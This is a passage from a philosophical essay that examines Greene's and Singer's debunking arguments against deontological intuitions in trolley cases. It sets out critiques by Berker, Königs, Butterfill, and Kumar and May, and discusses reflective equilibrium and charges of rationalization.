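Berker mainly objects that the argument from morally irrelevant factors does not depend on the neuroscience that made it famous. In his statement of the argument, the "emotional processing" that gives rise to deontological intuitions responds to such factors, but he says the argument is just as plausible without the word "emotional". Nor would it matter if the intuitions had a different evolutionary history, or if a single mental faculty produced both deontological and utilitarian judgments. The argument depends on which features of the world the judgments respond to and whether those features are morally relevant. Berker thinks Greene settled both questions by reflection, without experiment. If Greene relies on a judgment about moral relevance, the brain scans are therefore superfluous,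 and if he relies on the scans, he is left with bad arguments, such as dismissing intuitions simply because they are emotional.

To test how far this goes, Berker imagines the most favorable discovery a neuroscientist could make. Suppose that a part of the brain that is active whenever we commit some glaring logical error is also active whenever we have a certain moral intuition. If we can see no connection between the error and the intuition, he thinks we should keep trusting the intuition. For example, we would not give up the intuition that infanticide is wrong just because it shared a brain region with a fallacy. If we do find the same confusion in both, we should give up the intuition, but our reason would be the confusion, which the scan only helped us notice. He compares the scan to a mathematician friend's suggestion to try a particular theorem, which may lead you to a proof but is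 not part of it.

Greene replies that Berker conflates two claims. Greene accepts that his argument depends on a moral judgment that science does not supply, but denies that the science therefore contributes nothing to it. He compares his argument to one based on research suggesting that a defendant's race affects American juries' decisions in death penalty cases. Combined with the moral premise that race ought to be irrelevant, this finding implies that some of these decisions are unfair. The research clearly contributes to that conclusion, even though the moral premise comes from elsewhere.

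The comparison with juries is apt. Nobody could have known without experiments that far more people would accept using a trapdoor than using a pole, and Berker is wrong to say that Greene merely assumed which features provoke the objection. Still, the research on juries justifies reviewing their verdicts but not acquitting every defendant, and the experiments on personal force justify no more than a similar review of our intuitions.

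Greene and Berker disagree less about neuroscience than their exchange suggests. Greene says he never tried to draw moral conclusions from brain scans alone. He says the scans matter because they support his dual-process theory, which also has other support. The evidence for premise 1 came from asking passers-by to rate stories, not from brain scans. Berker's objection is therefore correct about brain imaging but fails as an objection to using psychology.

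Paulo (2018), in *In Search of Greene's Argument*, reaches a similar verdict by separating several arguments that Greene's critics tend to treat as one. Paulo considers Greene's argument from "personalness" sound as a demonstration that empirical research can advance ethics. He also thinks that Greene has a sound argument against deontology, but only if "deontology" has Greene's functional meaning, a pattern of judgments that certain psychological processes typically produce. He concludes that neither argument casts doubt on deontology as philosophers traditionally understand it or gives neuroscience a role of its own. This distinction between the two meanings matters little for the intuition about Push, which is a paradigm of what Greene calls deontological, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to extend the argument from this one intuition to a theory.

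Berker also objects that a deontologist could say utilitarian judgments are no better off, since they ignore things that do matter. Greene thinks dual-process theory is still essential for answering this objection. He replies that people who approve of pushing consciously apply a principle about saving more lives, while people who disapprove follow an automatic feeling whose basis they often cannot state. He infers that an argument like the one about personal force is unlikely to succeed against the utilitarian judgment.

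Königs finds two gaps in this inference. First, the intuitions that respond to personal force may be automatic, but that may not be what makes them unreliable. Second, even if it were, judgments that aren't automatic could have other faults. Someone who carefully applies a principle that leaves out something important will still get the wrong answer. Greene's reply also depends on the claim that utilitarian judgments come from deliberation, which is the part of the dual-process theory with the weakest evidence. Königs is right that the theory adds little here, because the case against the intuition about Push rests on the two premises about personal force and would be just as strong if the dual-process theory were false.

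### The argument from unfamiliar problems

Greene has since developed an argument that does depend on the theory. Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well for the common scenes that their designers had in mind, and a photographer with an unusual subject does better to adjust the camera by hand. Our automatic moral responses likewise owe whatever reliability they have to trial and error, through evolution, culture or personal experience. A problem is unfamiliar if we have too little of all three kinds of experience with it, and we would be very lucky if our automatic responses to such a problem were right. For Push, this gives:

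1. Automatic moral responses are trustworthy only on problems for which evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared them.
2. The feeling that it is wrong to push is an automatic response.
3. Neither evolution, culture nor personal experience has prepared people for Push.
4. So the feeling is not trustworthy.

Premise 2 is empirical and fairly plausible, at least for ordinary people's first reactions. Premise 3 also looks empirical, but it is in tension with the evolutionary argument. Singer says that the footbridge moves us because it is the *kind* of situation our ancestors were likely to face, whereas Greene's new argument works only if it is a kind they did not face. The two can be reconciled if people have long shoved one another but have hardly ever been able to save five people by shoving someone to his death, and so have had no occasion to learn how to respond when they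 can. On this reading, an aversion that is correct for almost every push also extends to the rare push that might be justified. This is probably the best case against the intuition, because it explains how a generally sound aversion could fail in this case.

Premise 1 raises the question of what automatic responses are supposed to be trustworthy *about*. Königs argues that Greene has shifted, without saying so, from asking which acts are wrong to asking which ways of thinking help us solve problems we agree on, such as getting groups to cooperate. A feeling may be a poor guide to solving such problems and still be correct about what is wrong. Bruni, Mameli and Rini (2014), in *The science of morality and its normative implications*, present the same difficulty as a dilemma for anyone who wants to use psychology to improve moral judgment. If "better" judgments are morally better ones, the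 standard is itself a moral claim and needs a non-circular defense. If they are merely more useful for goals that people share, that claim requires evidence, which is hard to get. In the case of Push, a society whose members would never shove a stranger to his death might cooperate very well, in which case the feeling would be useful even if it occasionally led to more deaths.

Königs also questions how well experience trains moral responses. Greene likens moral learning to learning to fear a hot stove, but a mistaken belief about incest or capital punishment causes no such pain, so people can hold one all their lives without noticing that anything is wrong. This objection is a problem for the debunker's opponents too, because if experience rarely corrects moral mistakes, we have less reason to trust automatic responses even in familiar cases, and no more reason to trust them in the footbridge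 case.

A better defense of the intuition would be that our responses are more adaptable than a camera's settings. Greene (2017) attributes such a view to the philosopher Peter Railton, who argues that intuition can be flexible and intelligent and can reflect a lifetime of hard-won experience. Fluent speakers understand sentences they have never heard, and someone with long experience of how people treat one another might similarly be able to judge an act she has never seen. If Railton is right, the newness of Push does not show that experience has left us unprepared for it.

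Beyond his conclusion about Push, Greene argues that we should switch to conscious reasoning on unfamiliar problems and that this favors consequentialism. Paulo judges this argument invalid. He also agrees with Micah Lott that the data do not show that deontologists' conscious reflection only restates their automatic responses. A person who distrusts her feeling about Push may still reason about rights and duties as deliberately as a utilitarian reasons about the number of lives saved.

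### Butterfill's version

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill has tried to extract the sound part of Greene's argument and leave the defense of consequentialism behind. In his lecture notes *Greene contra Ethics*, he offers what he calls a loose reconstruction, which puts getting a correct argument ahead of being faithful to Greene. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. A dual-process theory, which distinguishes faster from slower processes, explains ethical judgments.
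2. Faster processes are unreliable in unfamiliar situations.
3. So we should not rely on faster processes in unfamiliar situations.
4. When philosophers use a premise that they have not justified by inferring it from something else, they rely on faster processes.
5. The moral scenarios that philosophers consider are unfamiliar situations.
6. So philosophers cannot use such premises about particular scenarios in arguments that aim to establish knowledge.

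Butterfill calls a process "fast" if it uses little of scarce resources such as attention and working memory. The theory in step 1 therefore does not have to assign deontological judgments to one process and utilitarian judgments to the other, so the poor evidence for that assignment does not count against his argument. The argument applies equally to someone who immediately feels that Joe *should* push.

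Butterfill's argument includes no claim about which factors are morally relevant. He sees this as its chief advantage over a debunking argument about personal force, and in later slides, *Theoretical Objections to Greene's Argument*, he claims that it also allows him to avoid the regress challenge. He models the argument on our understanding of how objects move. People's quick expectations about moving objects serve them well enough in everyday life, but physicists use these expectations only to test a theory's predictions about familiar situations, not as evidence about unfamiliar ones.

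Butterfill's argument also applies to more intuitions about the footbridge case. His own example is the trapdoor version, which involves no personal force. The argument from morally irrelevant factors does not undercut the intuition of the 41 percent who object to that version, but Butterfill's argument would. In the slides, he extends the conclusion from particular scenarios to debatable moral principles.

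Step 2 is the hardest to establish. We know that quick expectations about motion go wrong in unusual conditions because we can watch what the objects do. We cannot check moral intuitions this way, so the evidence that fast processes fail on unfamiliar *moral* problems has to come by analogy from other subjects. Berker's complaint about heuristics also applies here, because we would need to know some of the right answers to show that the moral responses are unreliable. Butterfill could rely on a weaker claim, since the lack of any assurance that the intuition about Push is reliable may be enough to undercut it. Similarly, a thermometer that nobody has tested below freezing may work well there, but it would be rash to claim to know the temperature from its reading.

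Step 4 is doubtful for a different reason. A passer-by may answer in seconds, but Thomson and Kamm have thought about these cases for years and compared them with dozens of others. They might still say that they do not infer the wrongness of pushing from anything else. That would not show that a fast process alone sustains their judgment, because reflection could have led them to drop it but did not.

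Step 5 may also reintroduce a moral judgment. Every situation is familiar in some respects and new in others, so someone has to decide which respects count. Someone who thinks that deliberately killing an innocent man is wrong whatever it achieves will see Push as another killing, and killing is among the most familiar moral problems. Push looks new only to someone who thinks the five lives at stake might change the verdict. Butterfill could avoid deciding what matters morally by defining familiarity purely by what people have had the chance to learn from. But he would then need evidence about how far such learning carries over from ordinary violence to the footbridge, and experiments on trolley cases have not been designed to provide it.

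If all the steps hold, the intuition about Push no longer gives anyone knowledge that pushing is wrong. Butterfill says explicitly that this favors neither deontology nor consequentialism, and he allows that philosophers may still use such intuitions for other purposes, such as working out what consistency with them would require. A deontologist could still argue against pushing from other premises, and a utilitarian would still have to argue for pushing.

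## How much of a theory falls with the intuitions that support it?

Suppose one of these arguments works, and the feeling that it is wrong to push in Push is no reason to believe that it is wrong. Then a deontologist has lost one piece of evidence. How much this weakens the case for her theory depends on how much other evidence she has, and on whether the same argument discredits that evidence too.

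Philosophers often argue against utilitarianism by describing a case in which it recommends something that seems plainly wrong. Tersman (2007), in *Fresh Air?*, notes that Singer wants to use findings like Greene's to put a stop to this way of arguing. If he succeeds, he will have attacked deontology indirectly. He will have removed intuitions that counted as evidence for it, without finding fault with any of its principles. (Greene uses "indirect route" for something else, his argument from unfamiliar problems.)

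### An example with ten intuitions

We can use invented numbers to illustrate what this kind of attack can achieve. Suppose that deontology and utilitarianism are the only candidate theories, and that we initially think them equally likely. We then consider ten cases, and in each we have an intuition that we would be twice as likely to have if deontology were true as if utilitarianism were. If the ten intuitions are independent, each one doubles the odds in favor of deontology, so together they raise the odds to 1,024 to 1.

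A debunker then undercuts three of the ten intuitions. Those three stop counting as evidence for deontology, but they do not become evidence for utilitarianism. The remaining seven each double the odds, so together they favor deontology by 128 to 1. Discrediting almost a third of the evidence has lowered the probability of deontology only from 99.9 percent to 99.2 percent.

But if a single bias explains all ten intuitions, and we would have had them whichever theory was true, they are not evidence for either one, and the odds go back to 1 to 1.

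The debunker does not have to prove that there is such a bias. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a bias that would produce all ten intuitions whichever theory is true, and that without it each intuition had an 80 percent chance of arising if deontology is true and a 40 percent chance if utilitarianism is. The chance of our having all ten is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.197, if deontology is true, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.100, if utilitarianism is. The odds in favor of deontology are only about 2 to 1. If utilitarianism were true and we had no bias, the chance of our having all ten intuitions would be about 1 in 10,000, so a bias that seemed unlikely at the start becomes a serious rival explanation. With no chance of bias, the odds would be 1,024 to 1, and even a 1 percent chance would reduce them to less than 12 to 1.

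These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how strongly any real intuition favors a theory, and real intuitions are never fully independent. Someone who objects to pushing a man with her hands and also to pushing him with a pole hardly has two pieces of evidence. But the numerical example shows why debunkers look for a common cause. Discrediting individual intuitions does little harm to a theory with plenty of support, while modest doubt about all of them does a lot.

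The example also shows that debunking can raise the odds of utilitarianism no higher than 1 to 1, however many intuitions it removes, because removing intuitions against the theory only removes objections to it. Greene hopes for more. In a remark that Königs quotes in *Problems for Moral Debunkers*, he predicts that once science has revealed how our judgments work, "there will be nothing left for deontologists". Königs observes that Greene treats consequentialist answers as the default and expects everyone else to justify departing from them. But nothing in the example makes utilitarianism the default, and someone who has lost all her evidence on a question should normally suspend judgment. If there were more than two theories to compare, the others would benefit from the debunking as well.

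Removing objections can still change someone's mind if she has other reasons to be a utilitarian. Suppose those reasons favor utilitarianism by 500 to 1. With all ten intuitions counted against it, she leans toward deontology by about 2 to 1. If she sets aside three of them, she leans toward utilitarianism by about 4 to 1.

### Most deontological intuitions are untested

Königs thinks the deontologist is closer to someone who has lost three of ten intuitions, or fewer, than to someone who has lost all ten. His objection, the scope problem, is that a debunking argument applies to only a small part of its intended target. Greene and Singer rely mainly on dilemmas about killing one person to save several. But *Problems for Moral Debunkers* points out that people also have deontological intuitions about lying, promises, property, the distribution of wealth, obedience to the law and the treatment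 of animals. Berker calls it "preposterous" to suggest that deontological judgments concern only bodily harm.

Most people would say that a promise to give a dying friend's savings to her nephew still counts, even if a neighbor would enjoy the money slightly more and nobody would ever find out that you broke it. Experiments on footbridge dilemmas have no bearing on whether most people are right about this. They also have no bearing on the intuition that it would be unfair to make the poor poorer whenever the rich would gain a little more than the poor lost.

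Königs argues that the evolutionary explanation is incomplete even for dilemmas about killing. He describes three ways a bystander could stop the trolley with a heavy person's body: shooting the person off the footbridge with a rifle from about ten meters away, hypnotizing the person into jumping, or pressing a button that electrocutes the person through the rails when he is about to cross the track. Königs finds all three abhorrent. An inherited aversion to hitting and shoving doesn't obviously explain this reaction, since our ancestors had no rifles, hypnosis or electrified rails. Greene could answer that the victim serves as a means in all three cases, but he accepts that this factor has a fairly weak effect without personal force.

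Königs offers no data on these cases, and people may agree about them less than he expects. Pressing the button is a lot like opening the trapdoor, which most of Greene's participants approved of, but a large minority did not. An aversion to using one's own muscles cannot explain why. The scope problem holds for that minority, regardless of what everyone else would say about the rifle.

Trolley experiments give debunkers little reason to think that deontological intuitions come as a package, so that discrediting some would cast doubt on the rest. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* argues that even someone's overall pattern of answers to trolley dilemmas does not justify ascribing a general moral theory to them. A person who refuses to push someone in front of a trolley may still readily break promises.

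A better response to the scope problem is to explain other groups of intuitions separately. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* considers Isaac Wiegman's argument about punishment more promising than Greene's. Wiegman (not the Wiegmann of the order-effect experiments) tries to show that the intuition that wrongdoers deserve to suffer does not support the principles philosophers base on it, so debunkers have not entirely ignored desert. Singer suggests that people disapprove of abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia partly because Christianity dominated their societies for nearly 2,000 years. In 1974 he went further and asked why we should not assume that *all* our intuitions about particular cases come from discarded religions, "warped views of sex and bodily functions", or customs that once helped groups survive.

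But each of these explanations needs its own evidence, and the evidence about personal force does not help with any of them. A debunker who proceeds this way removes intuitions a few at a time, which is the slow method in the example. The quick method requires one fault shared by a large class of moral beliefs, and some philosophers doubt that anyone will find it.

### The debunker's dilemma

Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, argue that sweeping debunking arguments all fail in the same way. Such an argument needs two premises about a large class of moral beliefs:

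1. The beliefs are mainly based on a certain process.
2. That process is defective, for example because it is a poor guide to right and wrong.

According to Kumar and May, a debunking argument must show that an influence on moral judgments is both substantial and clearly defective, but the evidence always supports one of these premises at the expense of the other. They call this the debunker's dilemma and illustrate it with four arguments.

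The first comes from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent confirmation. Nobody thinks that the order or wording of a story affects what is right, so the second premise is secure. But Demaree-Cotton found that most judgments do not change with the framing. Many of those that do change only become milder or stronger. Kumar and May know of no experiment in which a change of wording or order led people to stop condemning someone who deliberately poisons an innocent coworker.

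The second argument concerns disgust. Daniel Kelly points out that disgust evolved to protect people from disease and works on a "better safe than sorry" principle, so it produces many false alarms. He concludes that moral beliefs based on disgust are unjustified. Disgust caused by something unrelated to the act, such as a bad smell in the laboratory, is a poor reason to condemn anyone, but it has very little effect on moral judgments. Kumar and May give the example of an average rating that moves from 5 to 15 on a 100-point scale of wrongness, which would leave the act on the acceptable side. When Landy and Goodwin combined the studies in 2015, they found a small effect, and no significant one after they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Disgust at the act itself may well influence people more, but then it may be a response to something that really is wrong.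 *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (May 2019) mentions, for example, the disgust people feel at corrupt politicians.

Evolution is the third example. Nobody judges an act wrong on the grounds that the judgment helps spread their genes, which would be a bad reason. People's moral beliefs come directly from concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty and returning favors. Natural selection may explain why humans have these concerns, but they are still relevant to morality. Kumar and May compare this to a child whose parent punishes her whenever she makes the parent angry. The child will learn a good deal about right and wrong if the parent mostly gets angry about lying, stealing and hitting, even though punishing out of anger sounds like a hopeless way to teach morality.

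The last example is Greene's argument about automatic responses. Kumar and May agree that personal force is irrelevant by itself. But it has a large effect only when the agent also harms someone actively and on purpose, so they think it is more accurate to say that people object to something like deliberate violence. That explains far more of people's judgments, and it is much less obviously irrelevant. It matters in the law of battery, for instance. Kumar and May answer the claim that automatic responses fail on unfamiliar problems by saying that it depends on the problem. Intuitions about property may make it harder to think clearly about modern inequality, while intuitions about autonomy and self-respect may reveal what is wrong with slavery, whatever its effects on total well-being.

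May presents the dilemma slightly differently in his own summary. His second premise is that the influence is morally irrelevant, whereas the one in the joint paper refers to a defective process. He also places Greene's argument on the other side of the dilemma. He accepts that it makes no moral difference whether someone pushes with his hands or flips a switch, but objects that people are not particularly sensitive to that difference alone and respond instead to how involved the agent was in causing the harm. Utilitarians think the agent's involvement is morally irrelevant too, but in May's view they cannot assume this when arguing against people who disagree. The two versions are compatible because whether Greene's first or second premise fails depends on how broadly he describes the influence.

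Kumar and May explain the trade-off by arguing that the moral beliefs in a large class are varied and have many causes, and that the same cause can be harmless for one belief and distorting for another. The more broadly a cause is described, the less likely it is to distort every belief it influences. They admit that an argument could in principle escape the dilemma.

### Replies on the debunker's behalf

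Kumar and May look at moral beliefs in general, but a debunker who targets an ethical theory needs to discredit only the beliefs that distinguish it from its rivals. Deontologists and utilitarians both condemn the man who poisons his coworker, so the stability of that judgment doesn't matter to their dispute. They disagree about hard cases, and Kumar and May say that framing is most likely to reverse "unconfident assessments about tricky dilemmas". Loop is such a dilemma, and Thomson used it to reject a principle. An influence that has little effect on moral beliefs in general might therefore be important for the few judgments that philosophers use to choose between theories.

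A debunker can also question whether the influence has to be the *main* basis of a belief. Kumar and May say that a lesser influence may weaken someone's justification without making the belief unjustified, which is reasonable for any one belief. But a theory draws on many beliefs, and small losses add up. Suppose a minor bias reduces the support from each of the ten intuitions from 2:1 to 1.5:1. Each intuition still supports the theory, but their combined support drops from 1,024:1 to about 58:1. That is a bigger loss than if the debunker had discredited four of them.

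Greene has a more straightforward reply about personal force. He can agree that people object mostly to deliberate violence and still point to the difference between the pole and trapdoor cases, as he did against Berker. If personal force decided the matter for about two in five of those who objected to the pole, its influence on that judgment is not minor.

A defective process may also influence many moral beliefs. One plausible candidate is favoritism toward oneself and one's own group, which Kumar and May themselves count as defective. It might affect what people believe about taxes, immigration, foreign aid and the animals they eat. But nobody has shown that it is the main basis of those beliefs, and showing this would not be an argument against deontology in particular, since many deontologists condemn favoritism.

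The dilemma generalizes from four examples. It is convincing against anyone who claims to have discredited all of morality, or everything in it that isn't utilitarian, but these replies show that it is less effective against a debunker who wants only to weaken the evidence from a few disputed cases.

### Giving up the cases and keeping the principles

So far the only evidence for deontology has been intuitions about cases. A principle can lose its support along with them. Many philosophers defend the Doctrine of Double Effect by pointing out that it explains why the bystander may throw the switch in Standard but must not push in Push. Kumar and May note that if people really distinguish the two cases because of some irrelevant factor, the contrast is no longer evidence for the doctrine. Anyone who believed it for that reason alone should stop believing it. (They add that the explanation of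 the contrast is disputed.)

Some deontologists, however, have other reasons for their principles. One may find it obvious that nobody should treat a person merely as a means, and may have thought so before hearing of trolley cases. Königs bases an objection on this in *Experimental Ethics, Intuitions, and Morally Irrelevant Factors* (2020). Greene uses a general intuition, that personal force does not matter morally, to override an intuition about a particular case. But if general intuitions usually outrank case intuitions, Königs says, arguments of this kind are "dialectically useless". A deontologist who accepts that ranking was never relying on the cases, so she can give up all her intuitions about footbridge cases and keep her principles.

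She may not even have to change her verdict. After the experiments, she can no longer use her feeling about the case as evidence. But if pushing a man in front of a trolley treats him merely as a means, she can still infer from her principle that pushing him is wrong.

Greene could refuse to rank general intuitions above case intuitions as a rule, but he would then have to explain why the general intuition that personal force is morally irrelevant should outweigh case intuitions here. He could answer that it is especially credible. A deontologist who feels strongly that Joe may use the trapdoor but not the pole might conclude that personal force matters after all, but few would, because its irrelevance is so plausible. This answer weakens Königs's objection somewhat, though the deontologist may still claim that her own principle is just as credible.

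Butterfill gives two replies to Königs in his notes *Quick Objections to Greene's Argument*. The first is that the ranking conflicts with a range of methods that philosophers use. Thomson, for example, gave up Foot's principle because of a case about a bystander. This is true, but it shows only that philosophers who work like Thomson cannot use the objection. The second reply is that Butterfill's own argument, that we should not rely on fast processes in unfamiliar situations, also applies to general intuitions. If it does, keeping the principles does not avoid the argument. But someone who has examined a principle for years is not obviously relying on a fast process, and it is even less clear what would make a principle unfamiliar than what would make a case unfamiliar.

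How vulnerable a theory is to experiments depends on how its supporters arrived at it. Peter Unger distinguished "preservationists", who fit their principles to their judgments about cases, from "liberationists", who start with general principles and tend to dismiss judgments that conflict with them. Nagel, in *Case specific moral intuitions as empirical facts*, remarks that liberationist theories seem relatively immune to evidence about case intuitions. Utilitarians often work this way, but Kantians can too. The most vulnerable deontologists are those who kept adding exceptions to a principle until it matched their reactions to trolley cases, because a debunker who discredits those reactions leaves them no reason to accept the exceptions.

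It is also unclear whether general intuitions deserve more trust than intuitions about particular cases. *Intuitions, experiments, and armchairs* (2014) names R. M. Hare and Singer among the philosophers who prefer to trust intuitions about principles. It rejects three empirical arguments for ignoring intuitions about cases, which appeal to disagreement, framing effects and debunking explanations, but it defends only the modest claim that some of these intuitions count as evidence. A principle may also seem obvious because we have only ordinary examples in mind. "It is always wrong to lie" sounds right until we imagine a murderer asking where his victim is hiding. Someone who ignored intuitions about such cases would have no way to correct a principle that was too simple.

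### Formal intuitions

Michael Huemer ranks intuitions more selectively in *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008). He agrees that culture, evolution and emotion can distort reactions to cases, and thinks they can also distort substantive principles, such as the principle that parents have special duties to their own children. He has more confidence in what he calls formal intuitions, which limit how our evaluations can fit together but don't imply that any particular thing is good or bad. An example is the intuition that "better than" is transitive, meaning that when one outcome is better than a second, and the second beats a third, the first must also be better than the third. It is hard to think of an emotion or a custom that would make people believe this if it were false.

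This protects the deontologist from debunking less than Königs's ranking does. The principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means is general but not formal, and she could easily have learned it from her culture. The utilitarian principle that everyone should maximize well-being isn't formal either.

Formal intuitions alone cannot settle which of the two theories is right, though they can create problems for a theory when combined with other judgments. Huemer's *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (2009) gives roughly this example. Ann and Ben are both in pain, and two dials control how much. The first adds one unit to Ann's pain and takes two units from Ben's. The second adds one unit to Ben's pain and takes two from Ann's. A deontologist who thinks it wrong to hurt one person for a somewhat larger benefit to another should apparently object to turning either dial. But turning both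 leaves Ann and Ben each with one unit less pain, which seems fine. She then has to either deny the formal principle that if each of two acts is wrong, it is wrong to do both, or say that the first act stops being wrong if the second makes up for it. Either way, the problem arises only because she judges that each turn is wrong and that turning both is not, and those judgments are not formal.

Tersman would question whether any intuition is safe merely because it is abstract. He suggests that ordinary habits of reasoning, such as looking for consistency and ignoring irrelevant differences, can explain why people accept a principle without assuming that it is true. He is discussing the idea that everyone's good matters equally, but the same suspicion could apply to formal principles. Huemer could reply that these habits serve us well in other subjects, where we can check the results, so an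 intuition is not suspect just because they produced it.

### Do the findings threaten reflective equilibrium?

Singer thinks the experiments discredit more than particular intuitions. He has long been skeptical of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and considered judgments until they agree. He thinks it wrongly treats intuitions as data that a moral theory should explain, when a theory is supposed to tell us what to do and "might reject all of them, and still be superior" to its rivals. He knows that defenders of the method allow background theories to overturn many intuitions, but he thinks such a permissive method is "close to vacuous".

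Tersman replies that Singer has confused two ways of explaining a belief. We can explain why someone believes that the earth is round by describing her schooling, or why the earth *is* round by describing how planets form. Reflective equilibrium requires a moral theory to give the second kind of explanation. If it is wrong to push, the theory should explain why it is wrong, but it need not explain why people believe that it is. Tersman also doubts that Singer really wants to let a theory reject every common intuition. Someone who denied that "better than" works as in Huemer's example, and also denied that we have any reason to prefer the better of two outcomes, might not be expressing a moral view at all.

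His main answer is that the method can accommodate the findings. If Greene has discovered that certain emotions distort moral judgment, a follower of Rawls can stop counting the judgments they affect as considered ones. This would not make the method vacuous. It was never meant to rule out utilitarianism, and a utilitarian could use it to defend that theory. It is a theory of how moral beliefs become justified, and it rules out other such theories. These include foundationalism, on which some beliefs owe part of their justification to something other than how well they fit with the rest, and particularism, on which moral beliefs can be justified without any general principles.

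Tersman is right that the method survives, but if someone excludes enough judgments, it might no longer help her choose between theories. If she discards all ten intuitions in the earlier example, both theories may fit whatever she has left.

Tersman takes another version of Singer's challenge more seriously. This version claims only that we can explain the intuition about Push without assuming that it is true, whether or not emotion distorts moral judgment. He compares it to the trial of a man accused of murdering Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister. Palme's widow picked the man out of a line-up, but someone had told her beforehand that the suspect was an alcoholic, and he was the only man there who looked like one. Her choice could therefore be explained without assuming his guilt. Although this did not prove him innocent, the appeal court acquitted him.

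Tersman fears that similar explanations are available for every moral intuition, including those Singer relies on. Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, he thinks we can escape this problem only by giving a believable account of how moral facts affect what people think, as physics and biology explain how a red surface leads people to believe it is red. He doubts that anyone can. Without such an account, he says, even a perfectly coherent moral theory would be like a coherent story of one's childhood based on memories from wishful thinking.

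That would threaten any method of moral argument, including Singer's. But it depends on the test that Sinclair found too weak, a test that would also count against expecting the sun to rise tomorrow. The court had a better reason to disregard the widow's choice. Given what she had been told, she would probably have picked the same man even if he was innocent. To discredit every moral intuition, a debunker would need to show something similar about each one, and it isn't enough to point out that an explanation leaves out moral facts.

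## Can an ethical theory be dismissed as rationalization?

A deontologist who gives up her intuitions about the footbridge and trapdoor cases may still have arguments for her theory. Greene and Singer regard these arguments as rationalizations of what deontologists already felt, and think a critic can set the arguments aside without finding the mistake in each one.

### Retribution and Nozick's argument

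Punishment is a good example. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even if punishing them benefits nobody. Utilitarians think that only benefits such as deterring crime can justify punishment. Some retributivists offer no argument beyond the common feeling that a murderer deserves to suffer.

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene tries to debunk the feeling that wrongdoers deserve punishment. Punishing people who failed to cooperate helped our ancestors to live together. Greene thinks natural selection encouraged this by giving people a direct desire to punish, rather than a desire for future cooperation and the ability to see that punishment helps to secure it. In the same way, it gave people hunger and did not leave them to work out that food keeps them alive. People therefore want to punish even when no good can come of it. Greene allows that wrongdoers might also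 deserve their punishment, but he considers that coincidence unlikely.

Even if he is right about the feeling that murderers deserve to suffer, a retributivist could still turn to an argument from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which Königs quotes in *Problems for Moral Debunkers*. Nozick argues that correct values have no causal power of their own and that a wrongdoer has chosen not to let them affect his life. Other people must therefore give them some effect in it by punishing him. As Nozick puts it, "we hit him over the head with them". This argument goes beyond the feeling because it tries to explain *why* murderers deserve to suffer. It may be a bad argument, but an account of how the feeling evolved does not show that it is.

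Königs points out that critics of religion face the same difficulty. Some psychologists think that humans readily see agents where there are none, because mistaking a boulder for a bear was safer than the reverse, and that this helps explain belief in supernatural beings. Even if the theory explained every religious feeling, it would not refute the many arguments for God's existence. To use psychology against those arguments, an atheist would have to claim that believers made them up to defend what they already believed, which is what Greene and Singer claim about deontologists.

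### Alice and the argument from coincidence

Greene asks us to imagine a friend, Alice, who goes on many dates and reports back after each one. She says that one man is brilliant, another is self-absorbed, and a third has a great sense of humor. After several years we notice that she has liked every man taller than six foot four and nobody shorter. Alice sincerely believes that she judges men by their wit, charm and kindness. We conclude, without having met any of the men, that she just likes tall men and that the reasons she gives are rationalizations.

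Greene says that to catch a rationalizer this way, you need to find something that predicts her judgments and then show that it has no plausible connection with the reasons she gives. He thinks that emotion predicts deontologists' judgments, and he doubts that the match is a coincidence. Thomson and Kamm's abstract theory of rights permits a bystander to throw the switch in Standard but not to push in Push, and people react with strong emotion only to the push. Kamm and Colin McGinn defend a duty to save a child drowning nearby but no comparable duty to save starving children far away, and the nearby child moves us more. Kant's theory requires us to punish wrongdoers whether or not doing so brings benefits, and people have feelings that incline them to punish.

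Greene suggests that Kant could have explained this agreement by supposing that God gave people feelings that fit the moral law. A modern deontologist who thinks that reason can discover her principles must instead explain how evolution and culture produced feelings that match moral truths that don't depend on feelings. Greene thinks it much more likely that the feelings came first and that philosophers invented theories to fit them.

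Königs calls this the argument from confabulation. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Sophisticated arguments for deontology are probably confabulated.
2. If an argument is probably confabulated, it does not count as evidence for its conclusion.
3. So sophisticated arguments for deontology are not evidence that deontology is correct.

Premise 1 is a claim about what philosophers do, and Greene and Singer support it with the coincidences and with research on how often people rationalize. Premise 2 relies on higher-order evidence about how well deontologists have reasoned.

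The coincidences count most against philosophers who claim to derive their principles without relying on their reactions to cases. If Kant had derived his views on punishment from pure reason, it would be surprising for them to agree so well with popular feeling. But Thomson openly tests her principles against intuitions about cases, so we should expect them to agree. A critic who discredits those intuitions gains little by also accusing her of rationalization.

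Kant's own writing contains some evidence of rationalizing. In a passage that Greene quotes, Kant says that the wrongness of masturbation strikes everyone who thinks of it, but admits that it is "not so easy to produce a rational demonstration" of this. He then argues that it is wrong because a man who masturbates uses himself merely as a means. Kant seems to have been certain of the conclusion before he had a reason for it.

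On another occasion Kant did the opposite, arguing that it would be wrong to lie to a would-be murderer about a friend hiding in your house. He stuck to his theory although the result feels wrong to almost everyone. Greene calls this a display of "true intellectual integrity" and treats it as an exception. He observes that modern Kantians try to explain away both this conclusion and Kant's views on sex. His advice for predicting which parts of Kant they will reject is to "follow the emotions". That may well be good advice, but it doesn't show that they are rationalizing. A Kantian who gives up an absolute ban on lying because it would get a friend killed may have noticed that the ban was mistaken.

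### The evidence that people rationalize

People do sometimes make up reasons for their actions. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Greene describes, people chose between several identical pairs of pantyhose laid out in a row. They tended to prefer those on the right, but explained their choices by citing a superior knit, sheerness or elasticity. When the researchers asked whether the position had influenced them, almost all denied it.

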